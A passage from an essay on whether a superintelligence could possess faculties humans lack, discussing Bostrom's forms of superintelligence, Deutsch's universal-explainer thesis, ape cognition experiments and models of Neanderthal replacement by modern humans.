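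Adding people helps a great deal, because the model can do many of its multiplications at the same time. A million people who made no mistakes and lost no time passing results to one another could finish the answer in 32 years. That is within a human lifetime, but the original model might write the same answer in less than a minute. A person simulating a rival by hand could therefore meet the weakest standard of competing, which is to match its results, but would lose any contest with a deadline.

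### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence where Vinge had distinguished two. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) quotes his definitions.

- A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster".
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance, across many general fields, far exceeds that of any current system.
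- A quality superintelligence is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter".

*Building Safer AGI* proposes restricting an AI's memory and processing speed, but warns that an AI no faster than a person could still be qualitatively superintelligent.

Bostrom admitted that the quality of intelligence is a murky concept and explained it with two analogies, the first between people and other animals. Elephant and whale brains probably have more raw computing power than human brains, and ants live in large, well-organised societies, but none of these animals has complex language or makes elaborate plans, while even small, isolated bands of hunter-gatherers do. He concluded that people owe their achievements largely to specific features of the human brain, and not just to speed or numbers.

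His second analogy is with people who lack one ability. People with congenital amusia, for example, can't recognise simple tunes, though their minds work normally in other ways. Their general intelligence doesn't replace the missing ability, which apparently needs its own brain circuits. Bostrom inferred that there may be talents no human has, and that a mind with one of them might gain as much from it as our ancestors gained from language.

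The second analogy supports step 1 better than step 2. Someone with amusia, who can't recognise a tune, can hold up a phone and let an app identify it, much as the colour-blind fruit picker uses his meter. But people with ordinary hearing knew there were tunes to recognise and built the app. If everyone had amusia, it is less clear that anybody would have thought of it.

Bostrom also suggested that having more minds might not be enough to solve a problem with many interdependent parts and no way to check a partial solution. He doubted that an office building full of hack writers could produce anything to equal Proust's *In Search of Lost Time*.

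A combination lock illustrates why checking matters. The lock has 30 dials with ten digits each, and each dial clicks faintly when it reaches the right digit. Someone who hears the clicks can set one dial at a time and open the lock in at most 300 tries. Someone who can't hear them has to try whole combinations, of which there are 10³⁰. If eight billion such people shared the work and each tried one combination per second, they would need about four trillion years to try them all.

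No realistic amount of time or number of people makes up for the missing ability here. A microphone would, as would a locksmith who called out the digits. With ten dials instead of 30, a million people could try every combination in a day, even at five seconds per try. The same missing ability can therefore be a small disadvantage in one problem and an overwhelming one in a slightly larger problem. Bostrom was right to qualify his claim when he wrote that quality superintelligence could solve problems that are "for all practical purposes" beyond the direct reach of the other two forms.

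### Whether more minds make more discoveries

Speed and numbers aren't interchangeable. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. Someone ten times faster would find it in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching separately would be only a little quicker than one. *Superintelligence 5* also suggests that a sufficiently fast mind can do anything a group can, except where the group benefits from its members' different knowledge and approaches.

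Bostrom's example of a collective superintelligence is MegaEarth, a planet with our technology and a million times our population. If one person in ten billion is a genius like Newton or Einstein, MegaEarth has 700,000 of them alive at once. He expected them and their many slightly less gifted colleagues to produce new ideas very quickly.

In the discussion that followed *Superintelligence 5*, one participant disputed that genius adds up in this way. Using four lists of important advances, he had estimated that the number of advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 from 1800 to 2000. The number of scientists had probably risen about as much, so the total number of advances hardly changed. He blamed the way science is organised, since researchers in a field can give attention to only so much new work, however many people publish.

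Others replied that the early scientists had made the easy discoveries. A physicist who had worked on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick, described how each publishable experiment had to be much harder than the one before. Both explanations fit the figures, but they have different consequences for step 2. If poor organisation is the problem, larger groups might achieve far more once they learned to coordinate. If the remaining problems are harder, the figures don't show that adding people is useless, because today's scientists may be achieving things a smaller group never could.

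A single measure of intelligence can hide all these distinctions. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) characterises superintelligence partly by a much higher Legg-Hutter score, which adds up how well an agent would do in every computable environment, giving more weight to simpler ones. Minds can differ only in degree on this scale, and two agents could have the same score even if one succeeded mainly where the other failed. *From AGI to ASI* also considers the best that a large, well-coordinated group of people could achieve, which is a harder standard for a machine to beat than any single person.

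Bostrom thought that if people can build any form of superintelligence, they have the same indirect reach as all three forms, meaning what a mind can achieve by building other minds. By this standard people lack nothing permanently, though a superintelligence would achieve the same things sooner. But the mind they built would have the ability, as the poodles' critics had pointed out.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

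The physicist David Deutsch denies that quality superintelligence is possible. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he argued that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be explained. *Book Review*, an online summary of the book, quotes his conclusion that "in every important sense, humans and AIs will never be other than equal".

Deutsch was answering the astronomer Martin Rees, who had suggested that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Deutsch to set out his case in the episode *David Deutsch*.

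1. A human brain can run any program, apart from limits on its speed and memory.
2. People can remove those limits with the same technology that gives a rival its speed and memory.
3. Perhaps a rival's brain has a special part for some type of thinking. That part is itself a computer, so an artificial device could do its job and be connected to a human brain.
4. A difference in hardware is therefore never permanent.
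5. As for software, people create explanations by guessing and then criticising their guesses. This method isn't tied to any particular subject, so nothing that can be explained lies outside it.

The first step concerns computational universality, and the fifth concerns explanatory universality, the ability to create and understand any explanation. Turing's mathematics supports only computational universality. The poodles show this, since they can carry out every step of a proof without understanding any of it.

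In an essay published by the Oxford Martin School (2012), Deutsch argued that computational universality makes artificial general intelligence possible, but that creating explanations requires a special kind of program, which people have and apes lack. He told Patel that someone could probably give an ape a fully human intellect, but only through intricate changes to its neurons. So Deutsch accepts steps 1 and 2 of the missing-faculty argument for apes, and denies only that there is another faculty of this kind for people to lack.

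Deutsch supports this with a comparison to number systems. The ancient Greek system could only write numbers up to a limit, whereas ours can write any whole number, so no other system can write a whole number that ours can't. Deutsch believes that human thought made a similar jump to universality. But a system that is universal for whole numbers can still have no way of writing one half, and someone who had never thought of fractions wouldn't notice that anything was missing. For the comparison to support his view, Deutsch has to show that human thought isn't missing some explanations in the same way.

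The second and third steps of his case also depend on changing people. If a surgeon gives someone a device that does a rival's special type of thinking, she can compete because she now has the missing faculty. The missing-faculty argument is about people who haven't had the operation. They need someone to work out how the device functions and build it, and a rival who already has the faculty may not want to help. Deutsch and Bostrom therefore disagree less about hardware than their conclusions suggest. Both think people could eventually reach whatever a superior mind reaches, and they differ mainly over whether the same people would get there.

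### Finite memory

Universality depends on having as much memory as a task requires, but every brain's memory is finite. Deutsch answers that people can add memory, as they already do with paper and computers. This works well for storage, but less clearly for understanding, which seems to require holding many parts of an explanation in mind at once.

The formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis from November 2026, which has 17 million lines, is a good test. A person who read one line every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would finish in about 16 years. She could check every step and still not understand why the theorem is true. Mathematicians deal with long proofs by grouping many steps into one idea, then grouping those ideas into larger ones. If someone can do that for every useful truth, finite memory is only an inconvenience. But some facts may depend on thousands of details with no simpler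 pattern.

Deutsch could reply that such a fact has no real explanation, so there is nothing for any mind to understand. That would protect his thesis but make it less important for competition, because a mind that could hold all the details at once could still predict and use the fact, and would beat one that couldn't.

### Differences between people

If everyone is a universal explainer, anyone without brain damage should be able to understand quantum computing. Patel pointed out that between 21% and 24% of Americans scored at the lowest level in a national literacy survey. People at that level struggle to add up a bank deposit slip or find the expiry date on a driving licence. He asked whether they could have created the theory of quantum computing.

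Deutsch said that with the right knowledge and motivation they could learn about it. He compared them to a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work. Some of Deutsch's relatives had to emigrate, and soon learned languages they had never expected to speak. He thought that people who can't read a driving licence in effect belong to a different culture, and would have to learn much more than one skill.

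Patel then brought up identical twins adopted at birth by different families. He said their IQ scores have a correlation of about 0.8, roughly the same as when one person takes the test on two different days, and he thought inherited differences in the brain explained this well. Deutsch replied that the similarity might have another cause. Perhaps IQ depends on how well adults treat a child between the ages of three and a half and four and a half, in some way nobody has identified, and perhaps twins share a trait that leads adults to treat them alike.

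This is a weak reply by Deutsch's own standards. *Book Review* explains that, for him, a good explanation must be hard to vary, meaning that its details can't be changed without failing to account for the facts. His suggestion about twins is easy to vary, since any age and any unknown trait would do as well. His account of motivation has a similar problem. If someone studies quantum computing for years and fails, Deutsch can always say that she didn't want it enough or that her existing ideas weren't ready for it.

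The twin studies don't refute him, however, because they measure how similar people's scores are under the conditions in which they grew up, not what a person with a low score could learn given excellent teaching and 200 years. Humanity can also compete without everyone understanding an idea, as long as some people do and can use it on behalf of the rest.

### What nobody would notice

In *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?*, published in Scientific American, the journalist John Horgan attacked Deutsch's thesis. He argued that natural selection shaped human brains for reproduction, not for understanding black holes, so we should expect our understanding to have limits. His example was quantum mechanics, Deutsch's own subject. Physicists accept it because its predictions are extraordinarily accurate, but most can't make sense of it, and few share the interpretation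 that Deutsch finds so clear.

Evolution makes limits plausible, but quantum mechanics is a poor example of one, since physicists can use it to build lasers whether or not it makes intuitive sense to them.

If people lacked a faculty altogether, they might not notice that anything was missing. Finney (1998) observed that a butterfly's picture of the world includes people only as large moving things to avoid. This picture is fairly accurate for the butterfly's purposes, but the butterfly could not learn from it that music or tax law exists. Our failure to think of anything unthinkable is therefore no evidence for Deutsch's view, because we would fail whether or not we lacked a faculty.

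Deutsch argues that believing in truths only a superior mind could explain is like believing in the supernatural, because such truths could excuse any failure to understand. This is good advice for scientists, who should keep looking for an explanation when a problem is difficult, but as an argument it overlooks the possibility of cognitive closure, which requires nothing supernatural. The world could be perfectly explicable to some minds and not to others, as is already the case with people and chimpanzees.

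Deutsch's thesis would look much less likely if another mind kept succeeding at something and people could neither follow its explanations nor find their own after a long effort. He has never thought language models are such a mind. The Spectator Australia quotes him as saying they are "not the way to achieve" general intelligence, and a University of Oxford programme lists a discussion with him in July 2026 on their limitations.

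AI's work in mathematics makes that position harder to defend. Deutsch told the investor Naval Ravikant, in *Deutsch Files III*, that people create mathematical knowledge the same way they create knowledge of physics. If so, a program that finds proofs of famous conjectures seems to do at least part of what he means by explaining, yet he believes the ability to explain arrives all at once or not at all.

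Deutsch might answer that a proof is not enough. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he thinks that human thought is mainly about choosing what to care about. He agreed that an AI would convince him if it worked out a quantum theory of gravity and could explain why it had picked that problem. This is a reasonable test of whether a program is a person in Deutsch's sense. But a program that failed it could still prove theorems that no mathematician had managed to prove, and that is what matters in judging whether it can compete with them.

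### One useful thing humanity could never do

In 2022 a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, writing as DragonGod, started a debate about whether human brains are universal. Human civilisation can build aircraft and rockets, which chimpanzees could never do. DragonGod asked for one equally useful thing that a superintelligence could do but humanity could not, even given the expected lifetime of the universe. Building a human-level AI to do it would not count.

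The replies suggested several things that humanity might never be able to do, but none was a clear example. An AI the size of a planet might notice small details in distant places and coordinate enormous projects around them without delegating. In Go, the only honest explanation of why one move is better than another may be that a neural network prefers it. DragonGod accepted that an AI able to follow many lines of thought at once might find ideas that no single human mind could, but thought humanity would reach the same results more slowly.

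This is some evidence for universality, but not much. A good answer has to be specific enough for people to recognise as useful, yet describe something they could never achieve. We can start working on most things we can describe that precisely. One participant asked which part of DragonGod's argument a chimpanzee could not have made about ants shortly before humans took over the world.

Another participant asked at what IQ a person becomes universal. If the boundary is sharp, it would be strange for ten points to make a person universal at that level but only save time above it. If universality comes gradually, some other mind could have more of it than the cleverest human. A defender of universality might answer that everyone above a fairly low level is universal, and that apparent limits reflect lost interest or a lack of time. No one in the debate offered evidence that could decide between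 these views.

The most searching reply was a thought experiment. You are trapped in a simulated universe with eternal youth, endless resources and a copy of everything people have ever written. You can summon as many companions as you like, as long as none is smarter than you. There is a way out that a superintelligence would quickly notice, and the question is whether you would ever find it.

These conditions provide nearly everything that is useless according to step 2, except a teacher who already knows the answer. You and your friends would probably escape eventually if you could recognise progress towards the exit, as with a lock that clicks, but otherwise you might search forever. One person who doubted he could solve the problem suggested bringing in a partner, having children and founding a society. That might well work, but perhaps only because some descendants would be cleverer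 than he was.

Several participants thought DragonGod's question had little practical importance, since an AI with a large enough advantage would be dangerous whether the advantage was of kind or degree. One of them compared people facing such an AI to a medieval lord facing someone who could make gunpowder. The lord could have learned the recipe in an afternoon if someone had taught him, but being able to learn it would not have helped him during a siege.

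## What apes lack, and whether that decided human dominance: experiments and models, 2007–2026

The medieval lord and the man with the gunpowder had the same kind of brain and differed only in what they knew. People who compare apes with humans usually assume that the brains themselves differ, and that this difference explains why humans came to dominate the planet. Even if apes lack a faculty that people have, people might owe most of their power to something else, such as their numbers or accumulated knowledge.

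### Relations between relations

In *Darwin's mistake*, Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) argued that many animals, including apes, can learn about relations they perceive, such as which of two stones is larger, but that only people can reason about how one relation resembles another. Even preschool children understand that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, although a nest looks nothing like a doghouse. Penn and colleagues thought people use the same ability to draw analogies, reason logically and explain events by things nobody can see, such as forces and other people's beliefs. An animal without it would be at a disadvantage in nearly every area of thought.

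Some animals nevertheless pass tests that seem to require this ability. In one test, an animal sees a pair of identical objects, AA, and has to choose another identical pair, BB, rather than a mixed pair, CD. If it sees the mixed pair EF, it has to choose GH rather than JJ. Chimpanzees, orangutans and a gorilla have passed with pairs of objects, and baboons and pigeons have passed with larger sets. Penn and colleagues replied that an animal could pass without any concept of sameness, by judging how varied the first display looks and choosing the option that looks about as varied.

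They supported this with a 2001 experiment in which Joël Fagot and colleagues taught two baboons and two people to match sets of 16 icons that were either all alike or all different. When the researchers cut the first set to two icons, the people's performance barely changed. The baboons still did well if the two icons were the same, but fell to chance if they were different. Entropy, a standard measure of variety, explains the baboons' failure. Sixteen different icons have 4 bits of entropy, two different icons have 1 bit, and any number of identical icons has none. A baboon that judges by variety can easily tell 4 bits from none, but may confuse 1 bit with none.

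The experiment shows that passing a test of reasoning doesn't prove that an animal reasons. But it involved only two baboons, which are monkeys, not apes, so it is weak support for Penn and colleagues' view that there is "compelling evidence of an absence" in all other species. They also described the gap as a difference in how closely minds approximate a system that manipulates symbols by rules. That is a difference in degree, which is odd given their title, though they thought its effects were profound.

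Commentators on *Darwin's mistake* asked, in effect, whether teaching or tools could close the gap. In *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, Wasserman (2008) noted that nobody yet knew which early experiences lead children to think about relations, and suggested that animals might do better if they had the same experiences. In *Taking symbols for granted?*, Lupyan (2008) accepted that animals don't handle such relations as people do, but asked whether the cause was people's external symbol systems. If so, apes struggle partly because they have no words or diagrams to think with, and giving them some would help only if they could learn to use them.

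Suddendorf (2008) argued in *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies* that the gap between apes and people looks so wide because all our closest relatives have died out. If they were still alive, we might see a gradual slope with no clear point at which the faculty appears.

### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

On a rival account, people are special mainly in how well they learn from one another. In 2007 Esther Herrmann, Michael Tomasello and colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. On tests about the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward, comparing quantities or choosing a tool, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68% right, and the orangutans 59%. On social tests, such as copying a solution or following someone's gaze, the children got about 74% right, but both species of ape got only about a third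 right.

Herrmann and colleagues concluded that people have special social skills from early in life, rather than more intelligence of every type from the start. According to this cultural intelligence hypothesis, those skills let people learn what others know, and their other advantages follow from that. In a 2003 paper that Penn and colleagues quote, Tomasello and Hannes Rakoczy had gone further, suggesting that a child who grew up alone on a desert island would have cognitive skills not very different from those of other great apes. Penn and colleagues disagreed because they thought language and culture couldn't fully explain the gap between humans and other apes, but nobody can ethically test the suggestion by raising a child alone.

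The scores have other possible explanations. The experimenters were human, which probably made the social tests easier for children than for apes. Equal scores on the physical tests also don't imply equal potential, because the children were only two and a half, and children go on to learn arithmetic while apes don't. A general advantage that develops slowly might hardly show at that age.

### More capacity and no new faculty

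Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024) argued in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* that people have no special faculty. They used the term "silver bullet" for theories that attribute human intelligence to one ability, such as grammar, theory of mind or reasoning about relations. Researchers tend to choose the ability they study, and they can't all be right. An adaptation for language would not explain mathematics or tool-making, or why people also outperform other primates at simple things such as remembering objects and learning quickly.

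They propose instead that human brains can store more information, and pass more of it between systems such as memory, attention and learning, in a given time. They attribute this to a larger number of neurons in the cortex, which human embryos produce over a longer period than other primates do. Evolution would then have needed only to extend an existing process. The evidence collected in *The prefrontal cortex* also points to a continuum between monkeys and people in the basic functions of that part of the brain, though people have a far better working memory.

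If Cantlon and Piantadosi are right, animals should partly succeed at supposedly human tasks and fail as the amount of information grows. In one study they cite, which fits this prediction well, some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys learned to open a puzzle box by copying others when the solution had one or two stages, but only three- and four-year-old children copied a three-stage solution.

A small change in capacity can make a large practical difference. Suppose that making a tool takes 20 steps, and an animal gets each step right 80% of the time. It completes the tool about once in 87 attempts. If it got each step right 99% of the time, it would succeed in about four attempts out of five. This difference is only one of degree, because the less reliable animal would eventually make the tool if it kept trying, though an observer might conclude that it couldn't. The missing-faculty argument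 needs a different kind of case, such as an animal that cannot hold four items in memory and so never recognises the pattern ABAB, however many times it tries.

Under the capacity theory, then, humans may still differ in kind from other animals even though they have no special faculty. The theory also gives no reason to expect new abilities to stop at the human level, because a still larger capacity might grasp patterns that no person can hold in mind. Its weakness is that its prediction of partial success is easy to meet. Almost any animal will get something right on almost any test, and someone who believes in a special faculty can say that the animal used a simpler method, as the baboons did.

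### Calls, evidence and imaginary juice

Studies in 2025 and 2026 found early forms of several more abilities often thought to be uniquely human. In 2025, Mélissa Berthet, Martin Surbeck and Simon Townsend recorded about 700 calls from wild bonobos, noting about 300 details of what was happening during each one. They found that bonobos combine calls into pairs whose meaning depends on the meaning of each call. In some pairs, one call modifies the other, roughly as an adjective modifies a noun. This is a basic ingredient of grammar, but language also requires combining such combinations into larger ones.

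Also in 2025, Hanna Schleihauf, Jan Engelmann and colleagues let chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda choose between containers, one of which held food. After the chimpanzees had used one clue to choose, the researchers gave them another that pointed to a different container. The chimpanzees tended to change their minds if the new clue was stronger and to stick with their choice if it was weaker. They also responded when they discovered that an earlier clue had been misleading. These choices are harder to explain as reactions to how things look, because the same clue led to different choices depending on what else the animal had learned.

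In 2026 Amalia Bastos and Christopher Krupenye reported tests of imagination with Kanzi, a bonobo who had learned to communicate with symbols. An experimenter pretended to pour juice into two empty cups and then pretended to empty one of them. When she asked where the juice was, Kanzi pointed to the cup she hadn't pretended to empty about two-thirds of the time, which was better than chance. In another test he usually chose real juice over pretend juice, so he wasn't simply mistaking one for the other. Because the tests involved only Kanzi, whose upbringing was very unusual, they leave open whether other bonobos can do this or whether his upbringing taught him to.

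In *Do chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) attribute preferences to virtual competitors?*, Rapport Munro, Allritz and colleagues (2025) tested whether 15 chimpanzees could use a rival's preferences to compete against it. In the first experiment, the chimpanzees steered through a virtual world on a touchscreen and caught animals to earn fruit. They had two faster rivals, a gorilla that chased only dogs and an elephant that chased only rabbits. After nine training sessions, each chimpanzee faced one rival and could chase either a dog or a rabbit. To succeed, it had to choose the animal that the rival didn't want. Neither the group nor any individual did better than chance, although some chimpanzees shouted and banged on the screen when a rival took their prey.

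Rapport Munro and colleagues were careful to rule out simple associations. The training included trials with two dogs, for instance, so that the chimpanzees sometimes caught a dog while the gorilla was there. To succeed, the chimpanzees therefore had to combine several observations to predict a rival's behaviour in a new situation. But low-ranking chimpanzees in an earlier study had avoided competition by going for food that a dominant animal couldn't see. A cartoon elephant may have mattered less to them than a real chimpanzee that might attack.

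### A chimpanzee's memory for numerals

Apes sometimes do better than people. In 2007 Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa described a young chimpanzee, Ayumu, who had learned to touch the numerals 1 to 9 on a screen in ascending order. In the harder version, white squares covered the other numerals as soon as he touched the first, so he had to remember where they were. Martin, Bhui and colleagues (2014) report in *Chimpanzee choice rates in competitive games match equilibrium game theory predictions* that at five and a half Ayumu was right more than 80% of the time, after looking for an average of 0.67 seconds. At that time nobody had shown that people could match both his speed and his accuracy.

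In an easier version, five numerals appear for 0.21 seconds before squares cover them. Ayumu beat university students at this too, but he had practised for years and they had not. In 2009 Alan Silberberg and David Kearns gave two people extensive practice, and both people reached about his level. So in the easier version, at least, the students lacked training rather than a faculty. People could close any remaining gap in the harder version by using a camera, if the rules allowed one.

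Matsuzawa thought that our ancestors lost some of this type of memory to make room in the brain for language. A loss like that would count against Cantlon and Piantadosi's view that people gained capacity in all areas. But the results from trained people weaken the evidence for a loss, and one gifted chimpanzee can't establish what the species can do.

### Chimpanzees in a guessing game

Martin and colleagues had pairs of chimpanzees play three versions of matching pennies by pressing Left or Right on a touchscreen. The matcher won food when their choices matched, and the mismatcher won a fixed amount when they differed. A match on Left earned the matcher as much food as a match on Right in the first game, three times as much in the second, and four times as much in the third, called the inspection game.

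In the inspection game's optimal mix, the matcher presses each side half the time and the mismatcher presses Right in four rounds out of five. Neither player can gain by departing from this mix alone. The matcher has a one-in-five chance of winning 4 units by pressing Left and a four-in-five chance of winning 1 unit by pressing Right, so both choices earn the same on average. Oddly, changing the matcher's prizes should therefore change only the mismatcher's behaviour.

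| Game | Matcher's prize on Left compared with Right | Best share of Right for the mismatcher | Chimpanzee mismatchers' share of Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal prizes | Same | 50% | 50% |
| Unequal prizes | 3 times | 75% | 73% |
| Inspection game | 4 times | 80% | 79% |

The matchers pressed each side about half the time, which was the optimal mix. Martin and colleagues also had two groups of people play the inspection game, one in Japan and one in Bossou, Guinea. Averaged over both roles, the people's choices differed from the optimal mix by 13.5 percentage points and the chimpanzees' by 2.0. The chimpanzees played many more rounds, but they were also closer to the optimal mix over their first 400, the number the people played.

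The chimpanzees seem to have paid more attention than the people to their opponents' recent moves, which had a stronger effect on their choices in a statistical model of learning. They also chose faster, taking about 0.66 seconds per choice compared with 0.9 for the people. However, the analysis of learning left out a quarter of the chimpanzees' sessions because an animal had pressed mostly one side. Including those sessions would make the explanation less convincing, though the overall choice rates stayed close to the prediction.

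The two species also played under different conditions.

- The chimpanzees were mothers playing their own offspring, while the people were strangers. Martin and colleagues thought that kinship should make play less competitive, which would not favour the chimpanzees.
- The chimpanzees played for food. The people in Japan had no financial reward, while those in Bossou had a strong one, but both groups played alike.
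- The chimpanzees may have had more experience with touchscreens, which could account for some of their speed.
- The people couldn't talk to one another, so the experiment took away one of their main advantages.

Martin and colleagues doubted that these differences explained the whole result, partly because people had deviated by similar amounts in many earlier experiments. They still called for more closely matched conditions before anyone draws a firm conclusion.

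No chimpanzee in the experiment played against a person, and playing close to the optimal mix does not necessarily mean beating an opponent. Suppose a woman is the mismatcher against a chimpanzee that presses each side half the time. She presses Right in two-thirds of the rounds instead of four-fifths, which is about as large an error as people typically made. She still wins half the rounds, as she would with the optimal mix. But the chimpanzee's average winnings rise from 0.8 units a round to 1 unit, because more of its wins are on Left, where a win pays more. Her own winnings don't change, so her mistake matters only if the aim is to end up with more than the chimpanzee.

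The result is still evidence against step 3 of the missing-faculty argument in contests of this type. The chimpanzees had no algebra or language, but neither would have helped them much.

### Dividing the credit between brains and culture

If apes can play some games at least as well as people, something other than skill at those games must explain why people have been to the moon. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to divide the credit for human success among individual brains, communication and population size. People far outnumber chimpanzees and communicate much better. Attributing more of our success to these advantages leaves less to attribute to individual brains.

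Yudkowsky considered a case for each side. Chimpanzees that could transfer skills directly from one brain to another would probably still not understand linear algebra in a million years, which suggests that sharing knowledge is useless to a brain that can't grasp it. On the other hand, no single human brain discovered electricity and put it to use. Speech and writing let thought accumulate across centuries, and perhaps our ancestors could gain that advantage only once.

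A simple calculation adapted from his example shows how a single gain of this type might work. Suppose each member of a group can use all its own ideas and a fixed share of the others'.

| Members | Share of others' ideas that each can use | Ideas available to each, counting its own as 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1% | About 11 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 1,000 |
| 100 million | 1% | About 1 million |

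A thousand members who share a little have far more to work with than a hundred million who share nothing, but even a thousand who share perfectly have far less than a hundred million who share a little. On these assumptions, most of the benefit comes from being able to share at all, and after that, numbers matter more than better sharing. Yudkowsky doubted that this was a complete explanation. He asked why the printing press made such a difference if people had already gained most of what sharing could give them.

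He also argued that better thinking benefited individuals. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If our ancestors had already been thinking as well as they usefully could, any improvement in the brain's efficiency would have led to a smaller brain that did the same work with less energy. Instead, brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. So extra thinking must have been worth the energy it used, though it may have been useful partly for learning from others.

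Joseph Henrich, a Harvard biologist, attributes human brilliance mostly to culture, the sharing of information in communities and across generations, according to Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023). *Humans 40,000 y ago developed a system of conventional signs* contains some evidence that the human brain alone was not enough. It compares rows of marks that hunter-gatherers made in Central Europe with protocuneiform, a forerunner of writing from Mesopotamia. By an entropy-based measure, the marks could have carried about as much information as the earliest protocuneiform, which appeared more than 30,000 years later. People apparently had the capacity for a system like protocuneiform long before they had a use for one, or enough accumulated practice to develop it.

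But culture doesn't achieve much without a human brain either. Kanzi grew up among people and learned to use hundreds of symbols, which is remarkable for a bonobo but far less than an ordinary child learns.

There may be no correct way to divide the credit between individual ability and shared knowledge. Suppose a species' achievements depend on the two multiplied together, and people have 10 times the ability of chimpanzees and 100 times their shared knowledge, so they achieve 1,000 times as much. People would lose 99% of that without their extra knowledge and 90% without their extra ability. These shares add up to more than 100% because most of the achievement needs both. The missing-faculty argument is right that an ape can't make up for its lack by living among people or by joining other apes. But it doesn't follow that one person could do what humanity has done, and a person alone in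 a forest with a group of chimpanzees might have trouble surviving.

### When a cultural advantage is enough

Neanderthals are a better test of what culture can do by itself, because their brains were so like ours. They lived in Europe and western Asia for around 300,000 years and disappeared by about 38,000 years ago, a few thousand years after modern humans had spread through Europe. In *Neanderthal brain and cognition reconsidered*, Schoenemann, Holloway and colleagues note that Neanderthal skulls were slightly larger inside, on average, than those of modern humans, and differently shaped. Researchers have long taken the shape as a sign of poorer language, planning or memory. But Scientific American's *Neanderthals may have been just as smart as modern human peers* describes a comparison of several brain regions in which the two species largely overlapped in size. This makes a missing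 faculty less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the size of a brain region is only a rough guide to ability.

In 2016 William Gilpin, Marcus Feldman and Kenichi Aoki published a model in which modern humans could replace Neanderthals of equal intelligence. They started from the equations that ecologists use for two species that compete for the same resources. Wakano, Gilpin and colleagues (2018) extended the model in *Ecocultural range-expansion scenarios for the replacement or assimilation of Neanderthals*. In their version, if N is the number of Neanderthals and H the number of modern humans, the Neanderthal population changes at the rate

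rN(1 − (N + bH)/M).

Here r is how fast the Neanderthal population grows when it has plenty of room, and M is the number of Neanderthals the land can support. How much the two species' needs overlap is measured by b. If b is 0.5, two modern humans use up as much of what Neanderthals need as one Neanderthal does. A matching equation describes the modern human population.

Gilpin and colleagues added culture to these equations. Better tools and methods let the same land support more people, so M rises with a group's level of culture. Larger groups also produce more innovations. An isolated group can therefore stay large and advanced or small and simple, which may depend on its history, without any difference in its members' brains.

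An invented example shows why a cultural advantage can be decisive. A region can support 1,000 people with simple tools or 3,000 with advanced ones, and b is 0.5. There are 1,000 Neanderthals with simple tools living there when 100 modern humans arrive with advanced ones.

1. The Neanderthals take up as much of the newcomers' room as 500 newcomers would. With the 100 already there, that leaves room for 2,400 more, so the newcomers multiply.
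2. The Neanderthals were already at their limit, so they begin to decline.
3. Once there are 2,000 newcomers, they take up all of the Neanderthals' room. No number of Neanderthals, however small, can then maintain itself.
4. The Neanderthals die out, and the newcomers level off at 3,000.

If both groups had simple tools, each would settle at about 667. If b were 0.3 instead of 0.5, about 110 Neanderthals would survive beside nearly 3,000 modern humans. So a group with inferior tools can lose most of its land and still survive, as long as its rival doesn't need quite the same things.

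The newcomers in this example keep their advanced tools even while they number only 100, although a group that small might forget how to make some of the tools. This is why Gilpin and colleagues found that replacement was more likely when populations grew faster than culture changed. According to Popular Archaeology's *Study suggests how modern humans drove Neanderthals to extinction*, the invasion could also start with fewer people if cultural and competitive advantages reinforced each other.

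Wakano and colleagues represented culture by the number of people with a useful skill, such as making small stone blades. Children copy a randomly chosen member of their group. Skilled people lose the skill at a rate γ, and unskilled people work it out for themselves at a rate δ. The share of skilled people settles at δ/(γ + δ). A group that needs 300 skilled people to support its larger population must have 1,200 members if a quarter of them are skilled, or 600 if half are.

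If a larger share of a group has a skill, that could mean that its members learn better, or just that the skill is easier to remember. The equations are the same either way, so archaeologists can't tell from the outcome whether brains or culture gave modern humans the advantage. The model shows that culture could have been enough. Feldman made this point to Stanford News in 2016, saying that modern humans need not have had a mutation that changed their brains.

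Wakano and colleagues assumed that no skills passed between the species, which favours the newcomers, though they admitted that such transfers may have happened. If Neanderthals were as intelligent as modern humans, it is not obvious why they couldn't have learned to make the same blades. Perhaps they did, or perhaps they rarely got close enough to watch.

### Replacement without any advantage

A year later, Feldman and Oren Kolodny asked whether modern humans had needed any advantage to replace Neanderthals. In *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration* (Kolodny and Feldman, 2017), they modelled Europe and the Levant as a fixed number of territories, each with one band of hunter-gatherers. At each step, one band dies out by chance, and a copy of another band, chosen at random from either species, takes its place. Occasionally a band of modern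 humans arrives from Africa and has the same chance as any other band of filling the vacancy.

In this model, neither modern humans nor Neanderthals are better at anything, but modern humans always replace the Neanderthals eventually because more modern humans can arrive if those in Europe die out, whereas no other Neanderthals exist to replace the ones in Europe. With 100 territories, a new band of modern humans has about a 1% chance that its descendants will eventually take over the whole continent. If 500 such bands each had an independent chance, the probability that all of them would fail would be less than 1%.

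The time this takes rises with the square of the number of territories, so doubling the number makes it take about four times as long. Kolodny and Feldman compared the results with an estimate that the two species coexisted for 12,000 years. With 5,000 people in bands of 50, chance would be too slow to fit that period only if a territory changed hands less than about once in 500 years. They thought territories had probably changed hands more often, though their best figures for this came mostly from much larger groups of settled farmers.

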